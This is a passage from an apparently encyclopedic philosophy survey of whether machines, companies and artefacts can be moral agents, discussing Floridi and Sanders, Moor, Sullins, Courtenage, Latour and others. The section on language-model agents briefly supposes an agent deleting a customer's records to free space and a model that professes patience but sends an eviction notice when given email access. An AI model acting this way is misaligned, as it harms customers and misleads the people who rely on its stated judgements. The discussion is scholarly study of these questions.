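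The conclusion about the fully modifiable program is consistent with Floridi and Sanders, who also say that the creators of artificial agents have responsibilities, but the conclusion about the unmodifiable program contradicts them, at least for users who cannot see the table. The distinction between the two kinds of table is also unclear. Any modifiable table, like MENACE's beads, can count as data on which a fixed procedure acts, and in this sense it is an unmodifiable table with many more entries. Even if the program can rewrite that procedure, the processor that carries out the rewriting still follows fixed instructions. So if an unmodifiable table rules out moral agency, it seems to rule it out for every program on an ordinary computer, unless someone can say at what level of detail the designer should examine the program.

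Floridi replies to the charge of ignorance that the choice of level is not arbitrary, because people can rank levels by how well they serve the model's purpose. He mentions the Elo system, which rates human and artificial chess players by the same method. That level is right for comparing playing strength, and the workings of a player's brain or program are irrelevant. Similarly, people who use an email filter need to predict and correct it without reading its code, and the user's view is good for that.

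This reply works for prediction, but moral judgement is a different purpose. A juror deciding whether a driver meant to hit a pedestrian wants to know more about how it happened. The juror may learn that the driver was having a seizure and did not act at all, which is a specific fact that excuses him. Someone who reads a filter's code finds no such fact and learns only that the filter works by some mechanism, which everyone already knew.

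Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, denies that any levels of abstraction are natural, whereas Floridi and Sanders use that word for levels at which learning software is an agent. Floridi and Sanders could probably drop the word without losing much, since a level can be useful without being natural. Lucas also finds the level they construct for morality too simple. This objection is harder to answer, because a simple description is bad if it omits something relevant.

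Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, argue that the theory omits the difference between behaviour and action. We explain why someone drinks a glass of milk by what she believes and wants, for instance her belief that milk will quench her thirst. All behaviour has causes, but only actions have reasons of this sort. The theory's three criteria concern only behaviour, and each is easy to meet on its own. Even a pendulum counts as autonomous. A program that screens job applicants may meet all three criteria, and its decisions may matter greatly to the applicants, but Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri point out that this does not show that the program understands justice or harm.

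Floridi and Sanders can answer that reasons become relevant when people ask about responsibility, and that "agent" is a broader term. Engineers do use the word broadly. But on this answer, the claim that the three criteria suffice for agency is partly a stipulation about a word, and the argument then depends mostly on the claim that such agents can be *moral* agents.

Another possible answer is that some machines could have reasons. Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, argues that a computer's behaviour could result from intentional states even if the computer is not conscious. Intentional states are states that are about something, as a belief can be about the weather. This would meet the objection, but only by giving up the idea that moral agency does not require mental states.

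### Whether being a source is more than being a cause

Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable for an evil if it is the source of that evil, but it is unclear what "source" adds to "cause". Powers notes that people "blame" earthquakes for deaths without meaning it morally, and that moral blame typically requires the violation of some norm.

A river that floods a village and drowns several people causes their deaths, but hardly anyone would call it accountable. Floridi and Sanders would say that the river is not an agent, yet it can meet their conditions of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Suppose the villagers have recorded local rainfall and the river's height for 200 years. The river is interactive because it rises after rain and covers the fields. At the level of these records it is also autonomous, because it sometimes rises without rain when snow melts in the mountains,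 which the records leave out. Each great flood also scours the riverbed, so the same rainfall later produces a different height. The river is therefore adaptable, because its interactions have changed the rule by which it changes state.

To exclude the river, Floridi and Sanders would need some reason besides what observers happen to know. A hydrologist who measured the snow and the riverbed would describe the river much better than the villagers can from their records. But someone with the operator's manual also describes MENACE better than the tournament observer does, and Floridi and Sanders still accept the tournament observer's level. The villagers can't see the riverbed, much as the users of commercial software can't see the code.

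A guard dog that bites a postman is a better candidate for accountability than a river that floods, because people can train a dog. Most people would not think the dog blameworthy, but its owner may retrain it or keep it indoors, and Floridi and Sanders observe that people punish or kill some animals that err. Identifying the dog as the source of the bite is useful to the owner, because the bite came from the way the dog has learnt to respond to visitors, and different treatment might change this.

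But if the owner had taught the dog to attack anyone in uniform, both the dog and the owner would have some claim to be the source of the evil, and the definition of accountability gives no way to choose between them. Floridi and Sanders could say that both are accountable and only the owner is responsible. That seems sensible, but calling something a "source" would then no longer suggest that the evil starts there.

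A spam filter might block a job offer because it has learnt from its user's habit of deleting messages from recruiters. Calling the filter the source is informative here too, because the engineer then knows to examine what the filter has learnt rather than, say, look for a fault in the mail server. If the filter has exceeded its agreed tolerance, it has also violated a norm, which Powers thinks blame would typically require. So accountability adds something to causation, because it picks out a cause whose conduct people can correct and, where they have agreed on a tolerance, compare with a standard.

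None of this is especially moral. Some car brakes adjust themselves as they wear. If one drifts out of tolerance and somebody is hurt, a mechanic can trace the accident to the brake, name the standard it failed to meet and reset the brake without calling it a moral agent. The harm and the standard are both morally important, but it is the people who set the standard, not the brake, who care whether anyone gets hurt.

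Himma would say the filter is not accountable, because an accountable agent, in his sense, has duties. Engineers can set a standard for the filter and adjust it to meet that standard, but the filter has no duty to meet it.

Floridi and Sanders reject any such link between moral agency and responsibility. Besides giving the examples of the child, the dog and Oedipus, they explain why they think people are drawn to the link. Judging someone responsible is itself a moral act, and the person judged is on the receiving end. They therefore think that those who insist on responsibility have stopped treating the person as an agent who did something and started treating him as a patient to whom others do something. This doesn't seem right. A murderer whom nobody ever suspects is still to blame for how he acted, even though no one has judged him, so his responsibility belongs to the description of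 him as an agent.

Floridi and Sanders's claim that people may say how a thing should behave without holding it responsible is more plausible. They are right about this, since we can say that a filter ought to let job offers through. But we can also say that a bridge ought to carry 40 tonnes, so being able to say how a thing ought to behave is not evidence that it is an agent.

### Levels that leave out designers and users

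Johnson objects that the user's view of a program is not suited to moral judgement. Someone could accept the criteria and the idea of accountability without responsibility and still raise this objection. Johnson and Miller (2008) reply directly to Floridi and Sanders in *Un-making artificial moral agents*. Powers describes Johnson and Miller's position as a refusal to "untether" computer systems from their designers and from the social conditions in which people make and use them.

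An observer who sees only the messages that enter and leave a filter doesn't see the engineers who chose what it learns from, the manager who accepted an error rate of 2%, or the user who never checked the junk folder. That level of abstraction may suit someone testing the filter, but it leaves out the people most likely to have done wrong.

Floridi and Sanders could give a fairly good reply. An observer can add observables that describe the designers and users, and the filter still meets the three criteria for agency as long as the observer cannot see its code. It loses its agency when the observer sees what the designers see. The same description can therefore include the people and still treat the filter as an agent.

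So the complaint makes the claim that programs are agents at some suitable level less interesting, but does not refute it. We can ask what the engineers, the manager and the user each knew and could have done, and it is hard to think of a further moral question about the lost message that we could answer only by calling the filter an agent too. Floridi and Sanders would point to cases in which every human involved acted reasonably and the harm still occurred. In such cases, the filter's conduct is the most informative thing to describe, though we could do so without the word "moral".

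Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, gives another reason to keep designers in view: their choices also shape what the machine takes in. He defines information as data with meaning. Any real situation has a practically infinite number of aspects, so data is always a selection that somebody or something has to make. In the hospital example, H and W both respond to the patient by recording selected facts about her health. A human nurse may also notice that she is frightened, even if no form has a box for fear, while an artificial agent records what its designers thought worth recording. Stahl concludes that computers "in their current form" do not grasp the meaning of the data they process, so they are not candidates for moral agency.

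Stahl's point about selection, made in 2004, is weaker now because programs that learn from raw images or text do part of the selecting themselves, although people still choose much of the material and decide what counts as success. But Stahl also holds that grasping meaning requires, among other things, a physical existence in the world. If he is right, better selection will not be enough for a program to grasp meaning.

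### Whether moral agency needs consciousness

Floridi and Sanders can accept Himma's point that it is irrational to punish something without feelings, since they do not want to blame programs. According to Coeckelbergh's summary, Himma also requires consciousness because free choice needs a capacity for conscious deliberation. This second argument works only if weighing options has to be conscious. A program can compare alternatives and pick one, so Himma needs to explain what consciousness would add beyond the experience of doing so.

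Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, has an answer. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experiences. Philosophers usually discuss zombies in order to argue that the universe does not consist entirely of physical things. Véliz uses them to ask whether something could be a moral agent without sentience, the capacity to feel, and she regards algorithms as a kind of functional moral zombie. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

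- Understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having experienced pain.
- Something that feels nothing cannot value anything. Its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps ranked by a number that represents their weight.
- Something that cannot value anything cannot act for moral reasons.
- Algorithms feel nothing, so they are not moral agents.

A care robot might give "avoid causing pain" a weight of 0.9 and "save time" a weight of 0.4, so that it slows down when a patient winces. If an engineer swapped the weights, the robot would hurry on, and the change would not matter to it. A nurse who slows down because the patient is in pain is doing something different, even if the two would look the same on video.

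The claim about pain is the weakest part of Véliz's argument. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they seem capable of understanding that it is wrong to hurt others. Véliz could reply that these people know fear or grief and can reason from those. But many wrongs involve no suffering, such as breaking a promise to someone who has since died, and it isn't clear which experience a person would need to understand them.

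The remaining claim, that valuing requires feeling, is plausible for the robot, whose concern for the patient is a single number that anyone can change. It would be less plausible for a machine whose concern for patients was stable, shaped its other aims and made it resist orders to hurt them. One might say that such a machine values the patients' welfare without feeling anything, or that it only behaves as if it valued their welfare. Semler (2025), who rejects the consciousness requirement, would not rule the machine out as a moral agent for lacking experience. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) defend the standard account, arguing that agency and mind are essentially connected. They accept that artificial systems play a moral role but deny that this makes them moral agents.

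Thought experiments about zombies do little to settle whether moral agency requires a mind. If a zombie plans and commits a murder, some people will feel that it has done wrong, while others will feel only that something terrible has happened. The two groups probably already disagreed about moral agency.

Floridi and Sanders could also accept everything Véliz says about valuing, because they claim only that artificial agents can cause good and evil, not that they act for moral reasons. The dispute about consciousness therefore depends on whether causing good or evil is enough to make something a moral agent. If it is, sentience is irrelevant. If a moral agent must at least be able to act for moral reasons, Floridi and Sanders are wrong even if sentience is unnecessary, because their criteria do not require that ability.

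### Coeckelbergh on the word "system"

Floridi and Sanders recommend their approach partly because it is not centred on human beings. They describe people, dogs, companies and programs as systems that pass from one state to another, and they call the view that morality belongs to humans alone "dogmatic". Coeckelbergh replies that a human-centred view need not be dogmatic, and that theirs is human-centred anyway. He argues that "system" is a human term, used mostly for things humans have made, and that a system exists only once somebody has decided that certain parts belong together.

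This is true, but it proves less than Coeckelbergh wants, because a concept can have a human origin without favouring humans. Humans also invented the word "mammal", and that gives them no special place among mammals.

The remark about drawing lines is more damaging. Someone who draws the line around the filter alone finds an artificial agent, while someone who also includes its user and the company that runs it finds an organisation with some software in it. Floridi and Sanders can analyse either system, but only after somebody has picked it out, and that choice settles much of the moral question.

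Coeckelbergh also objects to how they treat ordinary experience. He thinks they tell ordinary people that their moral sense of humans, dogs and robots is an illusion, and that technical analysis shows what these things really are. In his view, defenders of the standard account share this attitude, though they claim to know about mental states rather than system states. He thinks we could remain agnostic about both and attend to how artificial agents appear to the people who deal with them.

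This seems an unfair description of Floridi and Sanders. They relate every claim to what somebody can observe and refuse to speculate about what lies behind it. How a robot appears to the person talking to it could itself be a level of abstraction. Their actual disagreement with Coeckelbergh is over who chooses the level. Coeckelbergh leaves the choice to the participants in the interaction, whereas Floridi and Sanders leave it to the analyst, who may classify a spam filter as a moral agent even if no user sees it as one.

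### Which costs are avoidable

Floridi and Sanders name one main drawback of their account, that it enlarges the class of moral agents to include artificial ones, and they think the benefits outweigh it. The objections suggest a larger drawback, which is that the term "moral agent" loses part of its usual meaning. Calling something a moral agent normally implies that one can reason with it, reproach it and expect it to see one's point. On their account it implies none of this, and anyone who wants to convey it has to say "responsible moral agent" instead. Floridi and Sanders cannot avoid this, because their account is meant to separate agency from responsibility.

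The dependence on ignorance seems avoidable. Floridi and Sanders could call a system adaptable when the success or failure of its past conduct changes what it does next, whether or not anyone can see how. MENACE would remain adaptable with its boxes open, since it gains beads by winning and loses them by losing. The river would no longer count as adaptable, because nothing counts as success for a river, and a flood scours the bed in the same way whether or not anybody drowns. SmartPaint would no longer count either. However, "success" brings back goals, which Floridi and Sanders left out so that they could analyse groups and institutions. But companies have goals too, so including goals might not limit that analysis much.

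They can also require that any level suited to moral judgement include the people who designed, deployed and used the program. The filter would still be an agent at such a level, which would also include the manager who accepted its error rate.

Someone who finds the remaining drawbacks too serious could keep most of the analysis without calling artefacts moral agents. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) proposes the term "moral factor" instead.

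## Stricter conditions that machines might still meet

Several writers have proposed conditions for moral agency that are stricter than Floridi and Sanders's but weaker than those of the standard account. Most of these proposals require a machine to take account of moral considerations, or at least behave as if it did, but don't require it to be conscious or have free will.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

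Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguishes at least four kinds of agent, using a scheme he had published the year before:

- An *ethical impact agent* does things that have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one. So are the robots that ride camels in Qatar, because they reduce the demand for slave boys as jockeys.
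- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. Examples are the device that warns a pilot that the ground is near and the cash machine that must pay out the right amount.
- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out what to do when principles conflict.
- A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements about a wide variety of situations and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example.

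Machines can also be unethical agents. A home computer that sends spam because of a virus, for example, is an implicit unethical agent. One machine can belong to several kinds, and Moor accepts that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

Moor thinks robot ethics should aim at explicit agents, which he describes as acting *from* ethics and not merely according to it. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only to keep his customers acts according to honesty, but he would be acting from honesty if he gave it because cheating is wrong. Moor also says that an explicit agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them. This weakens the contrast, because a shopkeeper who only wants to keep his customers also acts as if he had a principle.

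Moor doesn't see why an explicit agent would need consciousness. A chess program plays well without it because the program receives adequate information about the game and processes it properly. He says much the same about free will. People have to overcome temptation and self-interest, but engineers might build a robot that, like an angel, doesn't have to. The comparison with chess is questionable, though, because a winning move is equally good whatever produced it, while many people think the moral worth of a kind act depends partly on why somebody did it.

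Moor expected critics to draw a "bright line" between full ethical agents and everything else. They might argue that only full ethical agents are ethical agents, or that no machine could become a full one. *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) defends the first argument and holds that the weaker kinds are not agents. This seems right about the watch, which Brey's term "moral factor" describes better, but less obviously right about a machine that weighs conflicting principles. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, the roboticist Winfield accepts Moor's scheme but warns that its steps are very unequal. He thinks the step from impact agents to implicit agents is fairly small, the next is much bigger, and the step to full agency is huge and would almost certainly require something close to human intelligence.

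### Functional morality

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen place machines on two scales instead of sorting them into kinds. The scales are autonomy, or what the machine has the power to do, and sensitivity to moral considerations. The magazine Yale Scientific gives the examples of a hammer, which has neither, and a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace. But the thermostat responds only to temperature, so it would respond the same way in an empty warehouse as on a hospital ward, where temperature can matter a good deal to a patient.

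*From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* distinguishes two stages of machine morality. A machine has *operational morality* when its designers can foresee the options it will face and program a suitable response to each. It has *functional morality* when it can assess and respond to moral challenges itself, which becomes necessary once designers can no longer foresee all its options. Engineers might work from the top down, by building in an ethical theory, or from the bottom up, by rewarding the machine for good behaviour as it learns. They will probably have to combine the two.

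Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, describe a machine without functional morality. Allen drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, and when he tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast, the pump rejected it. The card company's computer had flagged his account because he was almost 2,000 miles from home with no trail of purchases across the country. An employee removed the flag after hearing his story by telephone. The computer had enough autonomy to refuse a customer, but it could not hear his explanation or consider whether he might be stranded. The same shortcoming would be far more serious in an automated medical system that refused somebody a life-saving operation.

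Allen and colleagues postpone the question of whether such a machine could be a genuine moral agent, and aim for machines that act as if they were. A system that causes harm in ignorance may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but people are still harmed. This functional morality is therefore more a goal for engineers than a theory of moral agency, and a machine could achieve it even if the dispute between Floridi and Sanders and their critics remained unsettled.

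Even this goal may be too ambitious in some areas. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, thinks that machines are unlikely to have full moral competence, but that artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted domains of public morality, where moral sensitivity plays a smaller role. Checking benefit claims against published rules might be such a domain, but deciding how to tell a frightened patient about a diagnosis probably isn't.

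### Sullins's three conditions

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on Floridi and Sanders but adds conditions about how people have to interpret a robot. A robot is a moral agent if, at a reasonable level of abstraction, the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. *Is it significantly autonomous?* No other agent or user may be directly controlling it. This excludes remotely operated machines such as the Mars rovers and the Predator drone.
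2. *Is its behaviour intentional?* The behaviour must be so complex that people are forced to explain it by a predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm.
3. *Is it in a position of responsibility?* People must be able to make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent, as a nurse has to a patient.

Sullins argues that a robot's intentions and beliefs need only be apparent, since nobody can prove real intentionality in humans either. In his view, a robot's "belief" that it must care for its patients only has to guide how it deals with moral questions.

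Sullins compares robots with guide dogs. People have bred and trained dogs for their own purposes for millennia, so he thinks we can call a guide dog a kind of technology. Yet when a guide dog leads its owner safely across a road, people praise the dog as well as its trainer, whereas they would not praise a hammer. Sullins suggests that the dog may even have some small moral responsibilities, though he assigns most of the praise or blame for guard dogs and similar robots to their owners and operators.

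The responsibility condition helps with an example that Johnson has used against functional accounts. *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, by Tollon, reports the example when discussing her work with Noorman. A traffic light and a traffic officer perform the same function, but they are not morally the same. Sullins can agree, because we understand the officer's behaviour partly through her duty to the people at the junction, for instance when she stops the cars because a child has fallen over. We can understand why the light turns red without ascribing a duty to it.

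The conditions still depend on the observer. An engineer who can explain a robot's behaviour from its code need not ascribe an intention to it, so inspecting the code could end the robot's agency, as opening the matchboxes did for MENACE. Sullins is also unclear about how many robots qualify. He says that a robot nurse that met all three conditions would be impressive but is not yet available, but he also says that the modest robots of his day are moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction.

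He thinks robots that meet all the conditions will have rights as well as responsibilities. Scheessele (2018) is more cautious in *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*. He makes functional morality the threshold for any obligations towards a machine, and argues that these should never exceed our obligations towards plants and trees.

### If a company can be a moral agent, why not a machine?

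Philosophers who already accept companies as moral agents have a reason to consider whether machines could be moral agents too. List (2021) compares companies to AI systems because both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the social world. He tentatively concludes that AI systems could, under certain conditions, be responsible moral agents. He treats consciousness as a separate matter that might one day support a stronger moral status for machines.

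The parallel works only if a company's agency is more than the agency of its members. An invented example shows how it can be. A board of three will discharge treated waste into a river only if doing so is both legal and harmless, and it votes on the two questions separately. Ann thinks the discharge is legal and harmless, Bob thinks it is legal but harmful, and Cara thinks it is harmless but illegal. Each question passes by two votes to one, so the company goes ahead. The decision depends on the directors' opinions, but two of the three oppose it. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, holds that organised groups that qualify as moral agents can bear responsibility that does not reduce to that of individuals.

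Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, sets out the parallel between machines and collectives in detail before rejecting it. He names three conditions for responsibility, which are that an agent must control its action, aim at it, and know what it is doing, including that the result would be harmful. A company controls what it does by identifying options, evaluating them and carrying out its choice. Its plans and mission statements represent how the world is and how the company wants it to be, and its policies contain a concept of harm.

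A machine seems able to do all of this. It can rank available actions, represent facts and goals in memory, and detect harm using rules or examples. It may lack consciousness, but so does a company, and people still blame and boycott companies.

Courtenage's objection concerns control. In his example, X wants Z to suffer and secretly limits Y's options, so that Y can damage Z's reputation or empty Z's bank account but cannot leave Z alone. Y may still be responsible, because Y may really want to do one of these things. But if X tampers with Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of leaving Z alone, Y is no longer responsible, because Y is acting on beliefs and desires that X put there.

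Courtenage thinks that every machine, because it is designed, is like a person under permanent hidden manipulation. Its designers choose its goal and determine how it will pursue that goal, since otherwise they could not be sure that it would serve their purpose. Founders design companies too, but companies have human members whose wills the design does not determine. A board can adopt an environmental policy, for example, because its members care about rivers. He holds that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, and in a company it is partial. A machine may have users and supervisors, but they are not part of it as members are part of a company.

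Randomness would not help the machine, because its designers decided that it should follow the random result. The ability to rewrite its own code would not help either, because it would judge each revision by standards that came from the original design. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) similarly concludes that even if robots had all the capacities for moral agency, their history would deprive them of the autonomy that responsibility requires.

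The argument about rewriting seems to rule out human responsibility too. A woman who gives up her parents' prejudices also judges them by standards she got from somewhere, perhaps from a teacher or from other things her parents taught her. If this makes her revision unfree, nobody is responsible for anything. Sullins replies similarly to the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who argues that a robot is not a moral agent if its program decides whether it holds or drops a globe. Sullins says that culture and education program people too.

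Courtenage could answer that parents don't usually fix a child's aims in order to get some service from her. That difference is real, but it is one of degree, and he accepts that degree matters. He concedes that if designers gave a robot only a very general goal, such as making people happy, and left it to learn how, their influence might be weak enough for the robot to be responsible. He does not say how weak it would have to be.

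His argument also concerns only responsibility, so Floridi and Sanders could accept all his claims about control and still call the machine accountable in their sense.

### Six cases compared

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, recommend comparing robots with animals, groups and children, because each comparison supplies different arguments. The table applies the conditions of Floridi and Sanders, Moor, Wallach and Allen, Sullins, Courtenage and Himma, in that order. The thermostat is an ordinary one, the spam filter is considered from a user's view, and the company has working procedures for considering harm. The language-model agent uses software tools without a person approving each step. Some entries are debatable, particularly those that apply a scheme designed for machines to a dog or a child.

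| | Interactive, autonomous and adaptable | Highest of the four kinds | Functional morality | Autonomy, apparent intention, responsible role | Control, aim and knowledge | Free choice, and understanding of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Interactive only | Impact | No | None | No | No |
| Adaptive spam filter | Yes | Implicit | No | Autonomy only | No | No |
| Search dog | Yes | Impact | No | First two; role doubtful | No, lacks knowledge | No |
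| Five-year-old | Yes | Between explicit and full | In familiar situations | First two; small roles | No, knowledge incomplete | Partly |
| Company | Yes | Explicit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if its members' minds count |
| Language-model agent | Depends on what the observer sees | Implicit; explicit disputed | Disputed; likelier in narrow domains | Autonomy; the others disputed | Control disputed | No good evidence |

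The dog and the spam filter both meet the three criteria in the first column, but only the dog meets Sullins's condition of intention. It is natural to say that the dog is looking for somebody, whereas the filter's behaviour is easy to explain without an aim.

The child and the company differ most in their knowledge of harm. Courtenage excuses children because they do not fully grasp harm, but a company can define harm in its policies and have staff who apply the definition. It seems odd that a child who cries when she hurts her brother should know less about harm than a company with good written policies. Courtenage would say that the company draws on its adult members, but then its knowledge of harm depends on people who have feelings.

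### The language-model agent

A language model calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that training has adjusted to govern this calculation. Its *context* is the text it is processing, which may include instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. In a language-model agent, additional software lets the model search the web, send messages or run programs, and adds the results to the context so that the model can select another step.

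The agent is clearly interactive. It is also autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense if the observer sees only the conversation with the user, because it can take dozens of steps between messages.

Adaptability is harder. If *w* stands for the weights and *c* for the context, the model's output is *F*(*w*, *c*), apart from some randomness in the choice of words. Suppose a user tells the agent on Monday never to book a flight before nine. On Tuesday, in the same conversation, the user asks for a flight to Rome, and the agent ignores the seven o'clock departure that it would have chosen before. Whether it has adapted depends on what counts as observable state:

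- An observer who sees only each request and its result finds that the same request now leads to a different booking. The rule seems to have changed, so the agent is adaptable.
- An observer who can also read the context sees Monday's instruction there. The same rule, with the same weights, has received a different *c*, so the agent is not adaptable.
- If the developer later trains the model on its past conversations, *w* changes to *w*′. An observer who reads the context but not the weights sees the rule itself change, and the agent is adaptable again.
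- An observer who treats the weights as state too sees one fixed training procedure and one fixed *F*, and the agent is once more not adaptable.

If the developer retrained the model only on unrelated material, the third observer would see a change of rule but no adaptation, because the agent's own interactions did not cause the change. If adaptability were defined by the effects of past success and failure, it would mostly stop depending on the observer, as it would for MENACE. An agent that reads an error message and then tries another method has adapted under this definition, whether or not the observer can see its context.

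Language models fit Sullins's condition of apparent intention better than MENACE does. Anyone who opens MENACE's matchboxes can follow how it chooses a move. The developers of a large language model can look at every weight and still be unable to use the weights to explain a particular decision, so they too tend to say that the agent was trying to finish the task. This description is useful, but trying to finish a task may not be the intention "to do good or harm" that Sullins requires. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's records to free up space may have had no disposition to help or harm the customer.

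The other disputed entries depend largely on whether the model responds to moral reasons or only reproduces how people talk about them. Moor proposed testing a robot's ethical competence by comparing its decisions with human judgements or, better, by asking it to justify its decisions. A persuasive justification from a robot would have been impressive in 2007, but from a language model it is weak evidence of ethical competence. The model has learnt from enormous amounts of human moral argument and would probably produce good justifications whether or not they had anything to do with its decisions.

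A better test would change the facts of a case and check whether the decision changes. Researchers could, for example, give an agent 100 requests from tenants who want more time to pay their rent, each written in three versions. In the first, the tenant has been in hospital. In the second, he forgot to pay. The third keeps the hospital stay but changes the tenant's name and the order of the sentences. If the agent's decision changed in 70 cases when the reason changed, but in only four when the name and order did, it would appear to respond to the reason. If the figures were 70 and 55, much of its apparent moral judgement would be a reaction to wording. These numbers are invented, and real results could well differ between models and between kinds of decision.

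The researchers could also check the agent's explanations. If its explanation for granting the delay is the tenant's illness, they can remove the illness from the case and run it again. If the agent still grants the delay, the illness probably did not decide the matter, or at least was not needed. They should also let the agent act, rather than only ask what it would do, because a model might recommend patience in a questionnaire but send an eviction notice when it has access to email.

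A model that did well on such tests could reasonably be called functionally moral, at least about rent arrears, and counted as one of Moor's explicit agents. Moor thought computers' lack of common sense was probably the most serious objection to robot ethics, but language models have made it much weaker. Someone who agrees with Véliz would still say that the model does not care what happens to the tenant, and the tests can't show otherwise.

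Courtenage's condition of control gives no clear result for language models either. Most of a model's beliefs come from text by a vast number of people rather than directly from its developers, and users supply many of its goals. This resembles the weak design that he thinks might leave room for responsibility. But developers also deliberately train models to have certain dispositions, such as being helpful to customers, which resembles hidden manipulation, as he describes it, more than most upbringings do.

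### Asking what the ascription is for

More experiments could settle part of the disagreement about moral sensitivity. They are less likely to settle whether apparent intentions are enough, or how much influence from a designer excuses a machine, because people who agree on all the facts about a system can still disagree on these questions. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) argue that the debate is conceptually confused, has little practical effect, and is stuck between standard and functionalist conceptions of moral agency. They propose that philosophers stop asking which conditions a moral agent must meet and ask instead how, and how far, to include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency and responsibility.

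The question then divides into smaller ones. If the rent agent wrongly refuses a tenant who was in hospital, the housing office could require the agent to give reasons and let the tenant contest them. It could also withdraw the agent's authority to refuse people. Each of these measures might be useful whatever the agent's inner life is like. Accepting an apology from the agent would be different, because an apology is worth little unless the one apologising feels regret.

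The example also suggests a limit to the proposal. To see why it makes sense to ask the agent for reasons but not for an apology, we have to know what each practice requires of its participants, and this brings back questions about capacities. Stenseke has proposed a theory that bridges accounts based on capacities and those based on practices. Some combination of the two seems necessary. The housing office could require the agent to give reasons for its refusals, but that would achieve little if those reasons had no connection with its decisions.

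## Artefacts as moral because of what they do to people: Latour and Verbeek

A speed bump doesn't meet even the weaker conditions for moral agency, but it makes people drive more safely. The French anthropologist and philosopher Bruno Latour and the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek think effects like this are a reason to count artefacts as moral. They ask what happens when a person and an artefact interact, rather than what the artefact can do by itself.

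### The speed bump and the gun

*A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (Latour 1999) describes a university campus where engineers want drivers to slow down. A sign would appeal to the drivers' concern for students. The engineers instead lay a ridge of concrete across the road, and drivers slow down to protect their suspension. Latour thinks selfishness is more widespread than respect for law and life, at least in France, so the concrete works on more people than the sign would. The chancellor, watching from her window, is satisfied because the cars are moving slowly.

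Latour uses the word *delegation* for handing a task over to a thing or to another person. A speed bump, which the French call a sleeping policeman, looks nothing like a policeman but does his job day and night after the engineers have gone home. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), Latour suggests judging how much people have delegated to a thing by imagining what they would have to do without it. Without hinges, for example, anyone entering a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then brick it up again.

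A *script* is the behaviour that an artefact's design invites or requires from its users. The speed bump's script is to slow down or risk damage to the car. Scripts can also affect people in unplanned ways. Latour describes a door with a spring so strong that visitors have to hurry through and keep their distance from one another, or it hits them in the face. A hydraulic door-closer is gentler, but it works only if someone pushes the door hard enough, so his grandmother and his small nephews could not get in without help. He calls the behaviour that things impose on people "the moral and ethical dimension of mechanisms".

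The driver's goal also changes. A driver who might have slowed down to protect the students now slows down to protect the car. Latour calls such a change a *translation* of goals, and also illustrates it with a person holding a gun. Supporters of gun control say that guns kill people, while the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, replies that people kill people. In Latour's deliberately exaggerated version of the dispute, one side believes that the gun turns a good citizen into a killer, and the other believes that it only speeds up what the person would have done anyway.

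Latour instead describes someone who is angry and wants revenge but is perhaps too weak to take it. This person is the first agent, and the gun is the second. When the person picks up the gun, the two form a third agent, which may pursue a new goal. A man who only wanted to injure somebody may want to kill once he is holding a gun. The gun has changed too, because a gun that someone is aiming differs from one in a drawer. Latour calls anything that contributes to an action in this way an *actant*, since people rarely call things "agents". He concludes that neither people nor guns kill, and that the actants must share responsibility for the action.

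The example is plausible, but Latour gives no evidence of how often holding a gun changes what people want. The goal is new mainly for the man. The gun had no goal before he picked it up, except the function engineers gave it, which Latour counts as a goal. The example also shows only that the man and the gun both helped to cause the death, not that both can be blamed for it.

Latour applies the same idea to action in general. A B-52 bomber cannot fly without pilots, mechanics and runways, so he says the US Air Force flies, not the bomber. He argues that purposeful action and intentionality belong to combinations of humans and objects, not to either alone. People overlook this because things that work well attract no attention. A lecturer ignores the overhead projector until it breaks down, and only then notices its many parts and the people needed to repair them.

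### Latour's second thoughts

Latour's early statements about the morality of things are very strong. He writes, for example, that "no human is as relentlessly moral as a machine". He describes a morning when, in a bad mood, he decided to drive without a seat belt. The car flashed a light and then sounded an alarm, and after 20 seconds he gave in. He concludes that he, the car, its engineers and the police together made him moral. In his view, sociologists cannot explain why people behave as well as they do because they consider only people and their rather feeble norms, and leave out the part that things play.

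Latour was more cautious a decade later. In *Morality and Technology*, Latour (2002) describes a desk in which a drawer opens only if the other two are completely shut. He has obeyed this rule 20 times a day for ten years, and says he follows no other moral law so strictly. But he concedes that words like "obliged" and "authorised" do not show that technical objects have an obvious moral dignity in themselves. He says sociologists' contempt for matter had led him to exaggerate somewhat.

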